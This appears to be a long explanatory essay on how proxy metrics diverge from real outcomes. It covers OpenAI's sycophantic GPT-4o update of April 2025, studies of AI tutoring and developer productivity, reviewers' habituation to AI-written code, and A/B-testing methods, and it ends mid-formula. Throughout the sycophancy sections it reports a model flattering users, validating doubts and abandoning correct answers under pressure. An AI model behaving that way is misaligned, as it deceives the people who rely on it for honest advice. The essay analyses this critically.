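During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model's replies for several things, such as being correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The relative weights of these rewards shape the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined the new reward for user ratings with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

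An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shares a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on ratings gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on ratings | Total for the candid reply | Total for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

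If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards what users like, the candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. OpenAI did not give the actual weights and called its explanation an early assessment.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it was too easy to over-optimise against. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Someone who has just shared a business plan, for example, is less likely than a stranger to reward criticism of it.

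OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies before April 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on the comparison site LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Some employees warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to rely on it for later updates.

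### What the checks found

OpenAI made many candidate versions of the April update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. The standout was a version that staff called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

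| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it was slightly off |
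| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process | No result |

The A/B tests could provide little independent evidence because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used in training. Both flattery and greater helpfulness would improve a model's ratings.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to the team, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning to weigh against its numbers.

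OpenAI released HH because the people who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### From release to rollback

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to roll out the update.
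- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout finished, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".
- **Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives in every conversation, to reduce the flattery in the meantime.
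- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users should see it later that day, Fortune reported.

The replacement model still had the problem, however. OpenAI restored a late-March version called GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic.

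### What the update harmed

The update made ChatGPT's answers less honest. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model had leaned towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Approval rose even though the answers had become worse for users who wanted honesty. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much less honest the answers became. Lambert asks whether the updated model might still have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

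It is much harder to establish that the update harmed vulnerable users. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But HH, the updated version, was available for only a few days, while other versions of GPT-4o were the default from May 2024 until August 2025. Altman and other leaders were receiving worrying emails from users in March, before the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). That was two weeks before the update, so it can't have contributed to his death.

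The cases also don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. The Times reports that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to Raine but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions, so it is plausible that ChatGPT contributed. But among 800 million weekly users, many would have had a crisis anyway. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable figure for an earlier model or for people who don't use chatbots, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT raised that number.

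A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT has a similar limitation. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

Courts are now considering some of these questions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* covers the families' attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and they concern several models and many kinds of harm.

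Experiments provide better evidence that sycophancy itself can do harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published a study of 11 AI models in *Science* in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises the results. When people asked for advice about something they had done, human respondents endorsed their behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. These effects are far less serious than a psychotic episode, but the researchers could attribute them to the AI's behaviour.

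### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. To make the training signal less focused on the short term, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

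OpenAI designed GPT-5, released that August, to be less agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and within days OpenAI said it would keep GPT-4o available to paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Announcing the decision that January, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention sycophancy as a reason. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since most users had no access to it.

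OpenAI also remained under pressure to win users' approval. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said ChatGPT should top rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not gain too much influence again.

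### Return visits as a measure

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how many people return each day, week or month, and takes their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

Counting return visits avoids a problem with measuring time spent. If ChatGPT explains a lab result in two minutes instead of ten, time spent falls by 80% even though the user is better off. The user may well come back with another question.

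But HH did well on return visits too. People return to a chatbot for comfort as well as for help. Suppose two people have each quarrelled with a friend. One chatbot suggests that its user was partly at fault, and she apologises the next day and has nothing more to ask. The other assures its user that he was right, so the quarrel drags on and he comes back every evening for a week. The first chatbot gets one daily visit and the second gets seven, but a weekly count would record one user for each. Weekly and monthly counts are less affected by this kind of dependence, but they still don't show which user got better advice.

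Some people object that users who come back may be well served. One user told Altman to take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o "as a measure of success". In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson says that some users, especially socially ostracised or neurodivergent people, could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also warns that people who rely on one may grieve when they lose it.

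This objection is convincing when users can judge the result for themselves, as when a programmer keeps coming back because the code works. It is less convincing for personal advice, because sycophancy in the Stanford experiments made people more eager to return but less willing to repair a relationship. For such conversations, OpenAI would need to track users' wellbeing as a guardrail metric alongside return visits.

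Lambert thinks the update was a training and evaluation error, and reports that people who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies weren't thinking about retention at all. ChatGPT's flattery doesn't show that OpenAI was deliberately trying to keep people coming back.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models are still sycophantic, though the results depend on what a test measures. Some tests measure how often a model shares the user's stated opinion, and others how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls changing a correct answer to a wrong one "regressive sycophancy", to distinguish it from correcting a mistake when challenged, which improves the answer.

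Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to be objective and put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic.

| Measure | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
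| Correct answers after repeated challenges (different questions) | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Told both sides of the same conflict that they weren't in the wrong | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how readily they gave in to users. Even without special instructions, when users said they really liked a piece of writing or mathematical work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference.

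Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. A company that chose between these two by user ratings would pick the one that gives up correct answers more easily. Making the model more sycophantic than usual didn't raise ratings significantly further. The number of messages people exchanged with the AI didn't differ significantly between versions.

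In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions, so sycophancy did no detectable harm on this fairly easy task.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. But companies may find it hard to change one without the other. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

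Researchers also disagree about what causes sycophancy. OpenAI blamed user feedback for part of the April problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which measures sycophancy at different stages of training, disputes in its title that preference data are at fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

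Small changes to a test can also shift sycophancy scores. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that the scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites the concern that researchers usually let an AI judge decide what counts as sycophantic, without checking whether people would agree. A company comparing a new model's sycophancy score with an old one's therefore needs to test both models with the same wording and the same judge.

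## Why the gap is found late

OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days because users could see the flattery in the replies. But often the harm isn't visible in the work itself. It may appear only in a year of sales records, an exam next term or another team's workload, and by then people may have relied on the proxy for months.

### Rare outcomes need more data

Far more people click on a headline than buy the product, so an A/B test can detect a change in clicks much sooner than a change in orders. A common rule of thumb for the size of such a test is

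n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

- **n** is the number of people who have to see each version.
- **p** is the share of people who click (or buy) with the old version, so a 5% click rate is 0.05. The term **p(1 − p)** is the variance, which measures how much results differ from person to person.
- **d** is the difference the test should be able to detect. For a rise from 5% to 6%, it is 0.01.
- **16** reflects how much risk of error the tester accepts. The usual choice is a 5% chance of a false positive (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (the power). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

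For the kettle headline, which raised clicks and lowered orders, the rule gives:

| | Clicks | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with the old headline (p) | 5% | 0.20% |
| Rate with the new headline | 6% | 0.18% |
| Difference (d) | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| People needed per headline | 7,600 | about 800,000 |
| Time needed at 1,000 people a day per headline | 8 days | over 2 years |

Orders are 25 times rarer than clicks, which multiplies the number of people needed by about 25. The relative change in orders is also half as large (10% instead of 20%), which multiplies that number by another four. To detect the same 10% relative change, a test needs 1,567 people per group if the starting rate is 50% and 157,697 if it is 1%, according to Miller's *The Low Base Rate Problem*.

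The shop in the example showed each headline to 100,000 people. That is plenty to measure clicks, but a test of that size would detect the fall in orders only about 18% of the time. About 15% of the time, the worse headline would get at least as many orders as the better one by chance. A report that orders "did not change significantly" would therefore be very weak evidence that the headline was harmless.

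Serious software failures are rarer still. By the same reasoning, detecting a 40% rise in incidents, like the one at Meta, takes roughly 100 incidents in the comparison group. A team that normally has two incidents a month would need about four years to collect that many, whereas it can count its code changes every day.

### Results that come later

A larger sample doesn't help if the outcome hasn't happened yet. For example, teachers can mark homework the next day, but its purpose is to help students solve similar problems on their own later.

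Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when students practise with an AI assistant. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades.

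The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only its textbook and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes. Independent graders marked all the work.

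| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no significant difference) |

GPT Base produced a reversal, in which practice scores rose and exam scores fell. Because assignment was random, it's reasonable to conclude that the chatbot caused the drop in exam scores. The size of the drop is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30% lower. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm but produced a shortfall, because practice scores more than doubled while exam scores stayed the same. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have seen gains with both chatbots and could not have told which one was lowering exam scores.

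The students didn't notice either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

Bastani and colleagues think students mostly used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message was a request for the answer, and the chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in logic, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the slips. Students could also have learned wrong methods from the chatbot, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But students did not do detectably worse on exam problems if the chatbot tended to use faulty logic on the matching practice problem. If students did mostly use it as a crutch, a more accurate chatbot would not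 necessarily fix this, because copied answers would raise practice scores further and teach just as little.

The study took place in one school with a model from 2023, and students took the exam right after the practice, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later. The short delay also let the researchers find the harm quickly. A school that let students use a chatbot for homework all term might not discover the problem until the final exam, and without a comparison group it might blame the exam or the students.

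### Feeling faster

People often judge an AI tool by whether it seems to save them time. This impression is also a proxy, and an experiment from early 2025 found that a tool can seem to save people time while slowing them down.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial, which was run at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

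Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved 20%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, since their forecasts of which ones would take longest were fairly accurate. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had to guess how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings showed that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

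Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The slowdown was probably due in part to the developers knowing their projects extremely well, and to the projects being large and having strict standards. The tools are also long out of date. The trial is still evidence that skilled people can misjudge a tool's effect after many hours of using it.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and the researchers consider them unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without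 AI.

Some developers refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusal more likely. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has five tasks like that and five more that take two hours either way. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no effect.

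The results were also harder to interpret because one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. One participant says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

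As people come to depend on a tool, fewer are willing to work without it, which makes its effect harder to measure. In this case, the missing data probably made AI look less useful than it was. But the same problem would also hide harm, because a company whose staff all use AI has nobody to compare them with.

It is easier to ask people, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median answers to questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might correctly report building an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

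Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, although they may have overcorrected or done different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

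Because people are reluctant to give up AI, METR let everyone use it in a November 2026 pilot. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

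### Costs that someone else pays

A person may also judge correctly that AI saves them time but not see the extra work it creates for a colleague. The sender of workslop saves an hour and may never hear about the two hours the recipient spends on it. In software, the extra work often falls to the people who review a change or maintain it later.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that code reviewers resist broad, poorly explained changes that leave maintainers to do the author's preparation, but that they don't object to AI authorship itself. A manager who measures only how quickly the author finished would count such a change as a gain.

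*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had each grown several times faster than output. The data include no randomised comparison, so they can't show how much of these increases was due to AI.

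Maintenance costs build up more slowly. Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that if AI doubles how fast a team writes code, it must also halve the cost of maintaining each piece, or the team will eventually lose its gains to maintenance. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a small model shows why the problem would take so long to appear.

Suppose a team without AI can write one unit of code a month if it does nothing else. Each unit then takes up 2% of the team's time every month, for bug fixes and updates. A second team uses AI to write code twice as fast, but its code needs just as much maintenance per unit. The amount of new code each team can write in a month is:

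| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| After 1 year | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| After 3 years | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| After 5 years | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The AI team is faster for almost three years. A company that evaluates the tool after three months, or even a year, will find a large benefit and no sign that it won't last. By the time the AI team falls behind, its original managers may have moved on, and the cost will appear in the maintenance budget, where nobody connects it with a tool the company bought three years earlier.

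But Shore's warning that such a team is "trading a temporary speed boost for permanent indenture" is too strong for this example. After five years, the AI team has written about 46 units of code and the other team about 35. If all that code is useful, the AI team is still ahead but falls short of the doubling it expected. The result is a reversal only if much of the additional code wasn't worth having, or if the company badly needs to add features in year five. AI could also halve the maintenance time each unit needs, in which case the AI team would stay twice as fast throughout.

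### Early success and less checking

All of these delays get longer when people stop checking the work. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one report out of 50, and a manager carefully checks the first 20 reports. There is a 67% chance that the manager finds nothing wrong. If the manager then decides that checking is a waste of time and stops, the next 200 reports will go unchecked and contain about four serious mistakes.

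*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten such changes in open-source projects, mostly during the first half of 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

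Yu and colleagues think habit explains why reviewers approved more and commented less better than improvement in the agents does, though they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Developers updated all of the main agents in 2025, so better code could also have produced both trends. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, and the changes weren't getting smaller. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in these projects fell.

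In the study, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is weaker evidence of declining scrutiny than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, however carefully they have read it. The study makes declining scrutiny plausible, but confirming it would require counting the bugs that reviewers missed early and late in the study.

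*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI research code were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. The rate fell for changes with and without signs of AI use, so reviewers may have had too much to read. Wordier code would also lower the rate, even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change as before.

People may also check AI output less carefully when it looks polished. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what programmers say about reviewing, includes one programmer's comment that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard" and another's description of senior colleagues who approve code because it looks professional. These are opinions, but Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week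 in January 2026. About an eighth of the conversations produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these, users gave more detailed instructions and were more likely to clarify their goal than in the other conversations (by 14.7 percentage points). But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

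Anthropic mentions that work may seem not to need questioning if it looks finished, but it also gives less worrying explanations. People may test a program by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show, and facts matter less in web page design than in a legal analysis.

Many reviewers say that AI has made them more careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that when unsure about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it than if a human had. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 125 respondents (62.5%) said they now checked more deeply, such as by running the code themselves or testing unusual cases, because AI-written code can look clean and still be wrong. Some reviewers have probably become stricter while others have relaxed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 28% of reviewers became less likely to approve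 AI-written changes and 52% became more likely to. But the first two studies record only what reviewers believe about their own work, and such beliefs can be mistaken, as when developers in METR's first trial sincerely but wrongly said that AI had made them faster.

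## Measurements that reveal the gap

Impressions of AI tools can be badly wrong, so a company that wants to know whether AI helps has to measure results. It also has to choose carefully which results to measure, because a poor choice can make a broken product look like a success.

### Choosing what counts as success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave some users very poor search results. These users each made over 10% more queries and brought in over 30% more revenue. They searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the ordinary results were worse. Bing's top long-term goals included a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, so by those measures the fault looked like a great improvement.

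To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user starts 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, or 20 in total. After the fault, each session takes 2.5 queries, and the annoyed user starts only 9. That makes 22.5 queries, a rise of 12.5%, even though the user has begun to visit less often.

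An experiment can't use the number of users as its criterion, because the experimenters decide how many people are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a low number may mean people found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret because satisfied people come back, so Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of Bing's criterion. Another experiment, in which Bing deliberately worsened its results, supports this choice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users put more effort into refining their queries but "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently".

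Return visits are a less reliable measure for a chatbot, because people may come back for flattery. The number of return visits also changes slowly, so most tests are too short or too small to detect an effect.

AI answers have made clicks harder to interpret. If a search engine answers a question at the top of the page, a satisfied user may not click on anything. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's solution, in which trained judges review recordings of sampled search sessions and decide whether each query succeeded. A model learns to predict their decisions from behaviour such as scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries, then scores sessions in live experiments. In the judges' sample, which deliberately included many difficult sessions, 53% of queries without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of queries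 with a click had failed.

In one experiment, clicks improved, but the model estimated that fewer people were finding their answer without a click. The team investigated further instead of launching the change. Across about 4,000 experiments, the new measure showed a significant effect about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did.

The model makes many mistakes, however. Its average accuracy on successful and failed sessions is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hwang and colleagues also checked it on 12 experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly. The new measure moved in the same direction in seven, showed no clear change in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. Microsoft doesn't use the measure when a redesign interferes with the data the model needs, such as the record of what was visible on the screen.

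### Guardrails and long comparisons

A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse if a change is to go live. In one advertising test, Bing wanted to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of user engagement. Bing (2013) reports that adding extra links to the adverts raised revenue but made the user measures worse, probably because the adverts took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of adverts per search. The links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, without making the user measures worse.

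Guardrails cover only what someone thought to measure, and they often miss harm in small tests. Suppose the shop with the AI-written kettle headline had decided to reject any headline that caused a statistically significant drop in orders. With 100,000 people per headline, it would usually have missed the 10% fall.

A stricter rule accepts the new headline only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall in orders of more than, say, 5%. With 200 orders under the old headline and 180 under the new one, the interval runs from about 29% fewer to 9% more, so the new headline fails. But in a test of this size, a headline that sold as well as the old one would usually fail too.

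Adding guardrails also adds false alarms. If 20 independent guardrails each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one of them about 40% of the time.

Some harm takes longer to appear than a normal test lasts. A company can find it by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for months. Facebook ran a similar comparison by giving one group a ranking system with fewer quality checks. The biggest effect came from removing the checks against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months.

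Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases for a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that such reversals were rare and that the public literature overstates how common they are because they are interesting. They made exceptions for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Clickbait is a content-quality issue, so reversals may not be rare for AI-written headlines optimised for clicks.

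Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, recommend withholding from one group of users all the changes that a company launched because of the same proxy. If the proxy predicted a gain from each of 20 changes but users without them do just as well, the proxy isn't working. The comparison can't show which of the 20 changes fell short, though, and the group misses any real improvements during the test. A company that wants to test AI tools on its own staff may also struggle to find people willing to work without them, as METR did.

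### Predicting the long-term result

Companies can't wait two years before every decision, so they try to predict long-term results from short-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction. Their method starts with older records that include the short-term measures S, background facts X and the long-term outcome Y. The index is

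μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome for people with short-term results s and background x. A new experiment provides S and X but is too recent to provide Y, so the researchers use the index in its place. If they assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is

average index in the treated group − average index in the comparison group

The estimate is valid under three assumptions:

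- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** once we know someone's short-term results and background, knowing whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their long-term outcome.
- **Comparability:** short-term results and background predict the outcome in the experiment exactly as they did in the older records.

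Nobody can test surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results they already had. Employment rates from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct measurement's.

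Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests with the results after 63 days. The two gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Agreement was likely to be high because most results were not significant and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. When the predictions favoured a change, the 63-day result agreed 79% of the time and never showed significant harm. But the predictions identified only 65% of the changes that were significantly beneficial after 63 days.

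Netflix's index used only early measurements of the outcome itself. The workshop's experts said this simple approach is often hard to beat. They were more wary of predictions based on ordinary user records, because people with a lot of free time will be active both this week and next year, whatever the company changes. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

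### Scoring a proxy on past tests

A company that has run many long tests can check how well a proxy would have predicted their results. Suppose a shop has run 100 headline tests and knows, for each one, whether clicks changed significantly in the first week and whether sales had changed significantly after six months.

| | Sales fell | No clear change in sales | Sales rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks fell | 4 | 20 | 1 |
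| No clear change in clicks | 1 | 35 | 3 |
| Clicks rose | 3 | 25 | 8 |

Google researchers use two numbers to summarise such a table. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy changed significantly, here 61%. The proxy score is

(tests where both moved the same way − tests where they moved in opposite ways) / tests where the long-term outcome moved

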